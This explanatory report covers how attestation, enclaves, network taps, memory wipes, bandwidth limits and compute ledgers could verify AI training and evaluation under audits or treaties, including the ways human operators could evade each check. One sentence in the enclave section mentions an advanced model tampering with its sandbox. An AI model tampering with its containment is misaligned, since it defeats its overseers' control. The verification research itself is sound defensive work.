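A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a processor designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or changing its contents. Attestation is a statement signed by the hardware, identifying the chip and the software it is running. Both were commercial products long before anyone proposed them for AI treaties, because a company that rents a server wants to know that the server's owner cannot read its data or secretly run a different program.

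### From a key in the chip to the verifier's check

The chain of trust starts in the factory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works for current Intel and AMD processors.

1. During manufacture, the maker burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, along with a matching public key. The maker publishes a certificate for the public key, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
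2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing control to it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. Engineers call this measured boot.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes. The report also contains a random number that the verifier has just supplied, which proves that the report is new, and a public key that the enclave has just generated.
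4. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate, checks the random number, and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. If everything matches, it sends its data through a channel that only this enclave can decrypt.

A common way to combine the hashes is to chain them. For three layers L₁, L₂ and L₃, with h as the hash function,

r₁ = h(L₁),  r₂ = h(r₁, h(L₂)),  r₃ = h(r₂, h(L₃)).

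If someone changes one byte of L₂, both r₂ and r₃ change, and nobody can feasibly write a third layer that restores the expected r₃.

The verifier also has to know which software a hash stands for. Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, where anyone who compiles the public source code gets an identical file, and therefore the same hash. A verifier can compile the code itself or rely on others to do it, since one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. The processor's own firmware is closed, so the verifier has to trust the maker for that layer.

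The hashes describe the software as it was when it loaded. If the approved system lets an administrator log in remotely, the administrator can alter the software later without changing the report. Enclaves therefore run a cut-down operating system with no keyboard, screen or remote login. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could one day halt an advanced model that tampered with its sandbox, because the hash would no longer match. The system would have to keep measuring itself while the model ran, which measured boot alone does not do.

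The chip keeps the data secret by encrypting the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys at shutdown. The machine's owner should then be able to cheat only with the chip maker's help. This assumes the signing key never leaves the chip and the approved software has no serious flaws, and the second assumption is often the weaker one.

### What a sealed GPU adds and costs

Enclaves used to exist only in CPUs, which are too slow for large models, as IMMACULATE's prototype showed. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, which extends the enclave to the GPU. The GPU has its own attestation, and the hardware encrypts data traveling between the GPU and the CPU.

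Enclaves are usually said to slow computation by less than 5%. That figure comes from Nvidia, and the two pilot audits described below cite it but did not measure the slowdown. Even so, an enclave needs so much less computation than FlashProve that it can cover every request instead of a small sample.

A frontier model needs many GPUs, and the traffic between them also has to be encrypted. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate the work involved at about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours and perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so encrypting all of that traffic would take

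(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%

of its computing power. Encrypting everything that passes between the chip and its own memory would take about 11%. These are rough figures, and dedicated circuits could do the work instead. In April 2025, however, Nvidia's early release worked only within a single machine, and Trask and colleagues still list clusters of sealed GPUs as future work. Attestation is therefore cheap on the scale of one server, but its cost for a frontier training run is unknown.

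### Strangers with GPUs

Verification in a decentralized network usually means checking that a provider serves the model it bills for. An attestation report contains the hash of a program, which does not by itself identify a model, so the network has to approve a program that hashes the weights as it loads them and refuses to serve any whose hash is wrong. With an open model, anyone can compute the correct hash. A customer who checks the report then knows that a genuine chip is running the approved program with the right weights, and does not need to allow for rounding noise or wait for thousands of random audits.

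Chip keys also help against fake machines like those at io.net, because an invented GPU has no certificate from Nvidia. A network could ban a chip instead of an account, and the owner would have to buy another chip to rejoin.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* applies the same technology to privacy, by running customers' work in encrypted virtual machines on strangers' computers. WhatsApp does something similar on a large scale, though within one company. Its Private Inference service summarizes messages inside enclaves built on AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs, so that even WhatsApp's owner, Meta, should be unable to read them. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the service, and its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), lists more than two dozen problems, several serious enough to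 let an attacker bypass the privacy guarantees. If a company of Meta's size can make such mistakes, a small network probably will too, and should pay for an audit before it advertises its enclaves as secure.

The attestation covers only the sealed session. The owner can later restart the machine without the enclave and use it for anything, which does not matter to a customer who has already received the answer.

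### A laboratory and its examiners

In many safety audits, the laboratory does not want to hand over its weights, and the auditor does not want to reveal its test questions because the laboratory might train on them, even by accident. An enclave can hold both the weights and the questions without revealing either to the other party.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests. Anthropic and the institute each kept their asset on their own server and published a mock version with the same format and invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation using the mock versions.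 Both organizations then read the code, checked the attestation of an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, and signed their approval. The model and the questions went to the enclave, through encrypted channels, only after both had signed. The researcher received the results, and the enclave shut down.

Neither organization had to show the other its asset, but both could read all the code, including the model's architecture. That was harmless because the model was GPT-2, which is public.

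With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. People spent nearly 27 minutes of that agreeing on what to run, and moving the assets, running the test and returning the results took the other 1 minute and 11 seconds. The pilot showed that two organizations could approve and run a joint computation, but it could not show that either would trust an enclave with something valuable. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that this central milestone was still missing.

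The same article describes a more demanding pilot from 2026, in which outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model from Google DeepMind. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, ran one evaluation with questions on subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, taken from a reserve that the benchmark organization MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions.

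That statement requires more trust in Google than it appears to. The plan was to let each side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts called only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out of the enclave. Gemini used functions not in any open library, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering, so some code escaped this check. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system from its source code, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report.

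Trask and colleagues disclose all of this, and they define the guarantee as depending on the chip maker and the machine's owner not colluding. In this pilot, the machine's owner also owned the model. The arrangement is a good defence against test questions leaking into training data by accident, but it would be a weak one against a company determined to read them. An auditor who suspected that would want the enclave to run on another company's cloud, and would want to verify the report themselves.

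Attestation could also support a record of training. Petrie and Aarne describe work by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab in which keys in the processor and the GPU sign a list of the software, data and code loaded for a run. An auditor with the full logs could check whether the run used what the laboratory declared.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that regulators could apply the approach of the 2024 pilot at scale today. That pilot used five rows of data and a model from 2019, which is weak support for his claim, and even the Gemini pilot used a single GPU. His narrower claim, that confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, fits the evidence better. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations that will inform voluntary standards.

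### A monitor on every chip

Enclaves were designed for cloud customers, while *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware designed for treaties. A small guarantee processor next to each AI chip would monitor the chip's work and sign a certificate if the work followed an agreed rule. The data would stay where they are. A secure enclosure around both chips would protect them from tampering.

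An ordinary attestation report lists the software that the owner started, while a guarantee processor could examine the work the AI chip does. In one promising design, the processor sits on the only path by which data enter and leave the AI chip, so it does not depend on what the chip reports. It could also control the encryption keys for traffic between machines. If a rule limited a training run to 1,000 chips, the guarantee processors would share keys only among those 1,000, and no other chip could read the traffic. Changing the rules later would require the approval of parties named in advance.

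An enclosure that shows visible traces of tampering is enough to verify what a chip has done, because a covert adversary will not risk leaving them. A state that has openly left the agreement no longer cares about traces, so binding it to a promise about future use would require a stronger enclosure that permanently disables the chip as soon as anyone tries to open it.

Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready by 2027, in time for the largest planned data centres. They estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to build it into new chips, and that older chips would stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Work begun in April 2025 would finish between about the start of 2029 and early 2033. Only add-on devices or changes to existing firmware could arrive sooner, and those give weaker protection. They admit that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures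 now available.

### The search for electronics that two rivals trust

Even with a perfect enclosure, it still matters who made the chips inside. The same problem has existed for decades in nuclear arms control with devices called information barriers, such as CIVET, which keep a warhead's radiation readings secret and show inspectors only the verdict.

Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) explain that such a device needs both certification, which assures the host country that the device cannot reveal secrets, and authentication, which assures the inspector that the result is genuine. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, stress that both parties have to trust the same system. The inspector may suspect that a system built by the host passes every object, while the host may suspect that one built by the inspector records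 the readings.

According to Cankaya, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He cites a review that found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* still calls trust in the measuring system a major challenge, more than 20 years after the American project whose design it extends. Some physicists have tried to avoid the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes a method that protects the warhead's secrets by physical means rather than with electronics or software.

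A GPU is far more complicated than a device that compares a radiation reading with a template, so this history is discouraging for any treaty that depends on one trusted chip. Cankaya recommends that researchers give very low priority to chips that two rival states could both trust.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) anticipated much of this objection in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They suggest an open design in which engineers from rival states justify every choice to each other, because a hidden weakness is harder to slip in if someone has to explain it. If that fails, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the AI chip would run only when the processors' outputs matched. Both blocs would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie propose placing it inside nested enclosures, each from a different bloc.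 They suggest duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%.

Cankaya also relies on duplicates. In the sealed room he proposes for re-running sampled work, each side trusts only its own computer. The parts that both sides must trust are non-electronic. One is a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which copies a light signal so that each side can see what the other's device sends out. An inspector can check it with a microscope. This arrangement seems easier to negotiate than a jointly trusted comparison circuit on every AI chip, and it works with existing hardware. But it checks a sample of the work afterwards, whereas a guarantee processor could stop forbidden work before it began.

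### Who can open the case

In all three settings the suspect owns the machine and can take it apart. Researchers have published physical attacks on attestation. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

The owner of a card that earns less than $2 a day has little reason to pay for a laboratory attack, unless customers send it prompts worth stealing. An AI company could afford one, but it would need skilled staff who kept quiet, and it would risk prosecution if any of them talked. A state can do the work in a secret laboratory, practise on as many chips as it likes, and forbid its staff to talk.

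A state may also have influence over the manufacturer. Nvidia, AMD and Intel are American companies, so a Chinese inspector in an American data centre would depend on certificates from a company that answers to the US government. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre might trust the certificates, but China would have physical control of the chips and might suspect that they were being used to spy on it. Attestation by an American chip would therefore leave one side unsatisfied in either case.

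Guards can provide some of the protection the chip lacks. Cankaya treats physical security as a prerequisite, with continuous records of who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. He would also use seals and signing keys, but never as the only defence. Petrie and Aarne would use seals and round-the-clock cameras, as inspectors do when monitoring nuclear materials. Some old seals turned out to be breakable, but breaking thousands on camera without being noticed is much harder than breaking one.

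Inspectors would also have to monitor the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking one in every 1,000 finished devices for detailed testing and imaging. If a manufacturer slips 1,000 altered devices into production, the sample has about a 63% chance of including at least one. That many chips could finish the secret training run in the hypothetical cluster within a year, so sampling gives inspectors a fair chance of detecting cheating on that scale, provided the tests recognize the alteration. Stealing a model might take only one altered device, which would have a 0.1% chance of being sampled.

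For the most sensitive material, Harack suggests checking the committed records in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Both sides then have to closely guard only the hardware in that building, but the original records still have to come from a source the verifier trusts.

### Audits that can rely on attestation now

Attestation is already enough for a customer who buys answers from an open model, provided the software has passed an independent audit, because the chip maker has no motive to help the seller save a few cents. It is also enough for confidential testing of a commercial model when both sides mainly fear accidental leaks and the model fits on one machine. If the auditor thinks the laboratory might cheat, the laboratory should not both own the enclave and verify its report. Petrie and Aarne think enclaves may be secure enough for domestic regulation in general, because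 a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break them. That is plausible where the regulator can question employees and inspect the site, but less so where it sees only the signed reports.

Between rival states, attestation can be only one layer of verification. Petrie and Aarne see a use for it, combined with tamper evidence, independent sensors and intelligence work, while engineers develop more trustworthy hardware. Even then, it would cover only the machines that took part. A laboratory or state can switch on attestation in just the racks it wants an inspector to see, and the inspector will receive genuine reports that omit the rest.

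## Accounting for all of a data centre's computation

Inspectors for a treaty that limits training need compute accounting that covers all the time on every chip, whereas verification in a decentralized network can leave out what a GPU does between paid jobs.

If a site has N chips and the inspection period lasts T hours, the chips can supply N × T chip-hours. The verifier subtracts the hours hᵢ that it has confirmed for each declared job and is left with

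U = N × T − (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …).

The hypothetical cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 876 million GPU-hours available a year (N × T), and a secret run of 10²⁵ operations needs 6.9 million of them. The verifier can rule out such a run only if U, the number of GPU-hours unaccounted for, is below 6.9 million. Some of U will have innocent causes, because chips break down or sit idle between jobs. A dishonest prover can also hide computation by leaving chips out of N, claiming more hours for a declared job than it needed, or describing a forbidden job as a permitted one.

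The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that computing power suits verification because inspectors can measure it, for example in operations per second, and because only a few companies own much of it. Measuring it is harder when the owner of the chips wants the result to be wrong.

### A tap on every cable that leaves the building

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya and four co-authors) proposes putting network taps on every link between an AI data centre and the outside world. These devices copy or fingerprint the traffic, including any results sent out from a secret computation, which would be of little use to its owner if the results could not leave the data centre.

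1. The prover isolates its chips so that everything they send or receive passes through a gateway. Guards and sensors have to make sure that nobody adds another cable or a radio.
2. The gateway removes places where a message could hide. Every packet of internet traffic carries some numbers that its sender may choose freely, and the gateway replaces them with random ones that neither side controls. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the prover cannot signal through the gaps between them.
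3. The gateway hashes the contents of the packets in groups. The verifier receives the hashes and their times of arrival, and the prover keeps the plaintext.
4. The prover also keeps a manifest, a list of which prompts and replies went into which hash.
5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover sends the matching prompts and replies to a sealed facility for re-running. If the rebuilt packets give the same hash, the verifier accepts that the cluster did this work.

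Suppose the gateway hashes 150 packets at a time, and each packet carries one token. If reply A has 120 tokens and reply B has 70, the first hash covers all of A and tokens 1 to 30 of B. The next hash starts with tokens 31 to 70 of B. Without the manifest, the prover would have to search its whole archive for the right 150 packets.

The size of a group is a compromise, because one hash per packet would leave the verifier with a huge number to store, while one hash per month would mean repeating a month's work for a single challenge. Very small groups would also let the verifier guess their contents. A specialized chip can compute about 5 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, enough to try every plausible sequence of up to about seven tokens. The team therefore recommends at least ten tokens per hash.

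Storage would be affordable even in the team's worst case, in which 100,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second and every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting. Each year, the prover would have to store 1,260 petabytes of plaintext and the verifier 200 petabytes of hashes. Disks for the plaintext would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Packaging the tokens sensibly would shrink the volume by orders of magnitude.

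This calculation applies to a data centre that answers customers, whose steady output accounts for the chips' time. If producing the replies that left the building would have taken 95% of the cluster's capacity, at most 5% was free for anything else. A training cluster has much less contact with the outside, since data go in at the start and weights come out at the end. Hashes from the external cables therefore show little about the weeks in between, and the verifier needs taps inside the building to follow a training run.

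Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on the external links would add less than 0.01% to the cost of the data centre, and taps on the links between its machines about 0.2% to 1.5%. Internal traffic is so heavy that the verifier would probably have to sample it. Taps on the storage network would show which data and weights the machines load, and taps between GPUs would show the intermediate results of the calculation. Within a rack, however, GPUs usually communicate over copper, and a copper signal can't be split passively as light can. A tap would have to read the signal and send it on, which needs new hardware from the chip or switch makers. Cankaya expects that it would be at least a year before anyone could manufacture this hardware. Baker and colleagues concluded that tapping the connection between a chip and its memory would be very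 difficult.

### Small messages and fast cables

Rounding noise in a model's replies allows the largest leak through the gateway, as the section on random audits described. A much smaller leak, through faked hardware failures, is harder to close. Meta's experience training Llama 3 suggests one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 96 a day for 200,000 GPUs. A prover could fake failures at that rate and encode data in the point where each reply breaks off. With 8,000 possible points, each failure carries 13 bits, so the prover could send about 1,250 bits a day.

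Stealing a model at that rate would take millions of years. But 1,250 bits can encode about 70 tokens, or a short paragraph, which might be enough to give a general staff a secret model's answer to one question. Cankaya's team accepts that nobody can block every such channel and relies on other checks to show what the chips are doing. The team also does not restrict messages into the data centre, so the prover could hide instructions for a secret job in ordinary-looking prompts.

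The gateway also has to keep up with the traffic. The engineering company Amodo Design tested this in *Network Traffic Hashing* on a link of 400 gigabits a second, a common speed between racks in AI data centres. A server with 32 processor cores kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more when it used the faster algorithms, but fell behind with packets of 512 bytes or less. At the minimum packet size the link can carry 595 million packets a second, and no algorithm on that server could hash them all. A programmable network card did worse, reaching only about 162 gigabits a second, because each packet had to cross the card's memory twice. External links often run at 100 gigabits a second, so hashing speed is more likely to be a problem inside the building.

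The fast algorithms, AES-GMAC and SipHash, have another drawback, which is that they need a secret key to compute each fingerprint. A prover who knew the key could probably construct a false record to match a fingerprint, but without it the prover can't recompute the fingerprints to confirm that the verifier's device is sending only fingerprints. BLAKE3, an ordinary cryptographic hash, avoids this problem because it needs no key, but it reached the full speed of the link only with packets of 9,000 bytes.

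### Filling the memory with numbers

A tap does not detect a secret model that was already in the machines when the inspectors arrived. If the machines have to overwrite everything they hold, the owner must bring the model back through a tapped cable to keep using it, and the log will contain hashes that don't correspond to any declared job.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a test, called a proof of secure erasure, that lets a verifier check, without relying on the machine's own report, that its memory has been erased. The machine fills its memory with numbers that depend on a seed from the verifier, who then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. A machine that has kept a secret file lacks room for all the numbers, so it would have to compute the missing ones when asked, and the verifier sets a time limit too short for that.

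Each number, or label, depends on earlier labels. With H as a hash function, the label at location n is

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ)),

where p₁ to pₖ are other locations that the rules of the test assign to n. The machine cannot produce L(n) without first producing everything it depends on. Let γ be the smallest number of hashes needed to rebuild a missing label, and q the number that a cheat can compute before the time limit. The test is secure if q < γ. Amodo Design measured 40.9 million hashes a second on a server processor, which allows q = 40,900 in a limit of one millisecond, and chose γ = 65,536. A state that attached a purpose-built hashing chip to the machine might do better, so inspectors would still have to know what hardware is inside.

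Labels that take so long to rebuild also take a long time to create, because the machine has to compute and discard many temporary labels. The simplest version of the test needed about 61 hours to fill 130 gigabytes. Splitting the memory into smaller pieces made it much faster. Amodo Design estimates from tests on H200 GPUs that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, excluding the disks. These figures are corrected, since the first version of the analysis left out part of the security requirement. Including the disks, a wipe could take more than 24 hours, because a one-terabyte test drive averaged only 160 megabytes a second.

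If inspectors ordered weekly wipes, the 43 minutes would take up 0.4% of the machine's time, while a full day would take up 14%. Amodo Design suggests wiping several disks in parallel, or designing data centres that keep their disks apart from the chips. The only fully working device it has reported wiping so far is a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobby computer. The test erased more than 1.9 of its 2 gigabytes of memory. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) found existing methods feasible on connected household and industrial devices, though slow ones took several seconds. Network speed mattered more than they had expected from earlier work.

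Some memory has to stay unwiped to hold the program that does the wiping. Amodo Design hopes to keep this below one gigabyte per system. At four GPUs per tray, the hypothetical cluster has 25,000 trays, so the total could be up to about 25 terabytes. An owner could cut a one-terabyte model into a thousand pieces and leave one in each of a thousand trays. Reassembling the pieces would create traffic on the internal network, which is a good reason to combine memory wipes with internal taps. The trays would also have to be wiped at the same time, or the owner could move data from one to another ahead of the wipe.

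A wipe interrupts the machine's work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes lighter tests that do not require trusted firmware. One hashes data at a rate that only the GPU's own memory can support, so it runs slowly if the data are stored elsewhere. Others measure how much computing capacity is free. They give statistical signs that a GPU is busy but can't identify the work, so they seem more useful for choosing which machines to inspect than for accusing anyone.

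### Connections too slow for training

If a verifier only wants to know that a data centre is not training a large model, it could limit the speed of the cables without inspecting the data they carry. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this idea under the supervision of MIRI's technical governance team.

In a large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. After every step, the copies exchange gradients, the changes to the weights that each copy has calculated. For DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, the gradients take up 1.34 terabytes. At one step every ten seconds, a group has to send and receive more than 100 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 GPUs that serves customers exchanges only text with the outside and needs about 1.4 megabytes a second, so training needs roughly 100,000 times as much bandwidth.

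Sarbakysh and Moskvin connected two machines with two A100 GPUs each and measured the traffic between them.

| Work | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Training an 8-billion-parameter model | 2–3 gigabytes a second, continuously |
| The same training with rare exchanges (DiLoCo) | Bursts of 150–200 megabytes a second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Answering in text | About 10 kilobytes a second |

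A network traffic threshold of 1 megabyte a second separates training from other workloads. The obvious way to evade it is DiLoCo, which lets each machine train alone for 500 steps before the machines combine their results. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts of traffic between machines still exceeded the threshold.

Unlike an alarm, a hard limit on speed has to be judged by the delay it causes, because a patient owner could still send the same data slowly. At 1 megabyte a second, 100 gigabytes take 28 hours. Judging by its traffic, the ordinary run must have lasted about an hour and a half, so the limit would have delayed a cheat by about a day. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, a single exchange of gradients would take more than 15 days, while the 500 training steps before it would take less than an hour and a half. The limit therefore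 works best against the large runs that are likely to matter most under a treaty.

The bandwidth limit has several gaps, most of which Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe themselves. Reinforcement learning may fit under the limit because it consists mostly of generating text, with a small amount of training in between. Methods that adjust only a small share of the weights may also fit, as may any training done within one group of chips. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes limiting each group to the machines, memory and external bandwidth needed to serve the largest permitted model. Loading a model also breaks the limit, since a one-terabyte model would take nearly 12 days to load at 1 megabyte a second. The rules would therefore need an exception for weights that the verifier has already approved.

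The prototype measures traffic with software on the prover's own machines, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin call "trivially spoofable". They see the prototype as a way for companies to build confidence within one country. A treaty would need separate hardware to enforce the limit, and they report that Amodo Design has built a prototype of such hardware.

Even a perfect speed limit shows only that a data centre is unlikely to be training a model. In the system overview, Cankaya argues that totals such as the share of compute used for training are too coarse to check compliance with many rules, including a ban on using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. For those rules, he wants evidence that identifies every run of a model.

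### A company's ledger of its own chips

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think totals would be enough for a different purpose. Their four-step scheme is meant to let AI companies slow down by moving computing power away from research that makes models more capable, and to let them show outsiders that they have done so.

1. The company logs every job with its GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time. For a research job it adds the person responsible, the code, the data and any further jobs that it started. For a customer's request it adds the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the reply will later feed into training. It also keeps the transcript, unless the customer has a contract that forbids storing it.
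2. AI classifiers and human staff sort the jobs into categories. A job counts as capabilities work if it helps to make models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much capacity stood idle.
3. The company publishes the share of each category, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of projects from outside the capabilities category, for example 30 of them.
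4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a company that is not slowing down.

| Use of computing power | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development on capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with replies later used in training | 2% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

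In this example, 66% of the computing power improves capabilities, counting the replies used in training. In the example of a company that has slowed down, 20% improves capabilities and 51% goes to customers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes such requirements for American companies and recommends extending them to other countries as soon as possible.

The company writes the whole log itself, and no second company holds a copy of the records, unlike in Du and colleagues' billing protocol. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that with additional measures an auditor could limit the error to about 6%, even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. They reached this estimate by argument, and no auditor has tried the scheme on a company.

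They worry most about two loopholes that a company could use without telling an outright lie. It could have capabilities work done on computers the log doesn't cover, or it could log that work under another category. They suggest requiring the company to state explicitly that it does neither, in a publication that carries penalties for false reports. That might also make chief executives check on their own staff, who could hide jobs from the leadership as well as from the auditor.

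A developer can also divide one large job into pieces that each look too small to matter. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, and their paper, *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, derives a detection method from what cloud companies can realistically observe. A cloud company has some reason to cooperate because the developer is only its customer, but a laboratory that owns its data centres would have to report itself.

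### Seven training runs in a 6% error

The hypothetical cluster can perform 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If 6% of that were unexplained, it would amount to

0.06 × 1.26 × 10²⁷ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is enough for more than seven training runs at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

This error may be acceptable for Dean and Larsen's purpose. A company that reported 20% for capabilities work but was really at 26% would still have cut that work substantially from 66%. But enforcing a treaty that banned every undeclared run of 10²⁵ operations would require accounts accurate to within 0.8% for this cluster, and to within 0.08% for a company with a million similar GPUs.

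The comparison is a little unfair to the auditor, since an error of 6% could consist of thousands of small unrelated misjudgements, while the parts of a secret training run have to work together. If the company hid a run of 10²⁵ operations as a single project under other research, the run would make up about a sixth of that category, and a random sample of 30 projects would almost certainly include it. The auditor would then have to recognize it from its description and code. A careful cheat would report the chips as idle instead, which leaves the auditor no output to re-run. In Dean and Larsen's example, idle chips account for 7% of capacity, nearly nine times what the secret run needs. Power meters could help expose this, because a busy GPU uses far more electricity than an idle one.

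Verifiers could also check taps and company logs against each other. An auditor with only the log has to trust its total, and hashes from the external cables reveal little about the research inside the data centre. Within one country, where the auditor can also question staff, a log with a few physical checks may well be enough to verify a slowdown. Between rival states, verifiers would treat the log as a declaration to test against the taps.

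### Data centres that nobody declared

All these methods work only on data centres that inspectors know about. If a state also has an undeclared one, inspectors will find nothing wrong in the declared site's accounts. Cankaya and his co-authors put undeclared sites outside the scope of their design, and no improvement to the taps would reveal them.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need power lines, cooling, network connections and thousands of advanced chips from a small number of manufacturers. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence and strategy, compares them with missile silos, which satellites could count, and with biological weapons, which a country can make with equipment that also makes beer or vaccines. A training cluster falls between the two because it is easy to see from above, but the same chips may do permitted research, commercial work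 and military work.

How easy it is to find a hidden site depends on what the treaty forbids. A state needs about 800 GPUs of the kind in the hypothetical cluster to perform 10²⁵ operations in a year. If each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site uses about 1.1 megawatts, which would not stand out at a factory or a university. The state would need about 80,000 GPUs and 110 megawatts to perform 10²⁷ operations a year. Satellite images and electricity records have a reasonable chance of revealing a site of that size, but they probably wouldn't reveal the smaller one.

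For small sites, tracking the chips is more promising. If every manufacturer reported its output and every owner had to register, inspectors could compare the two lists and look for missing chips. The records would have to be accurate, since 800 missing chips would be less than a thousandth of a production run of a million. Chips that a country bought before registration began or made in its own factories would be harder to trace. A state could also rent capacity in several other countries and divide the work among them, so those countries would have to take part. Even a small secret programme needs engineers who know what they are building, and one of them may reveal it.

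The regime described in War on the Rocks combines these sources. A jointly run secretariat would compare the records of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring, and ask for access to a site when the evidence suggested a violation. National intelligence services would presumably supply many of the leads. They may be reluctant to explain how they got the information, and the accused state is very unlikely to open a military base to inspectors because of an unsupported allegation.

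### What Washington and Beijing might accept

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the treaty needed inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. According to the essay in War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical expert. Each government had decided how much uncertainty it could accept, and inspections were also an opportunity to spy. The two governments disagreed about other matters too, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

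An AI treaty would need a similar decision about how many GPU-hours may remain unexplained. The essay argues that any attempt to reduce that number is likely to expose more secrets. To confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, inspectors might ask about chip inventories, connections, workloads and traffic. The answers could also show them how quickly a rival can mobilize its computing power and which sites do military work. Better AI makes this worse, because software that is better at finding a forbidden run is also better at drawing conclusions from harmless records. A state must therefore consider what its rival could learn by using future AI systems to analyse records handed over today.

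The essay proposes filterable monitoring, in which inspectors receive the answer about compliance separately from all other information, and the inspected state can confirm what the inspectors collected and kept. It describes this as unproven for AI data centres against a hostile state.

By this standard, the taps on external cables do fairly well. The contents stay with the prover, who can see every hash that leaves. But the number of hashes per hour would show how busy the data centre is, and a sudden drop might reveal that the owner had moved its chips from serving customers to training. Dean and Larsen's disclosures would be harder for a rival state to accept, or at least to offer, because they show every two weeks how much a company spends on improving its models. Speed limits reveal very little, but they can be used to check only one thing.

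The essay considers an agreement in which each country announces its large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them, with no limit on what either may train. Both might want this if each expected the other to keep advancing and thought that no lead would last. A country that expected a decisive and lasting lead would have no reason to announce its runs. Accounting methods can't give the two countries a shared interest in such an agreement, but they could make that interest easier to act on.

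Researchers from the US and China have begun to discuss what they could build together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper from the Safe AI Forum, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. They describe three approaches that could complement each other, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. A company log with an outside auditor would probably count as oversight, and a network tap as infrastructure. They do not promise that either government will accept a particular mechanism. The mechanisms differ in maturity, and they call for more research and testing, and for talks with authorities and industry in both countries.

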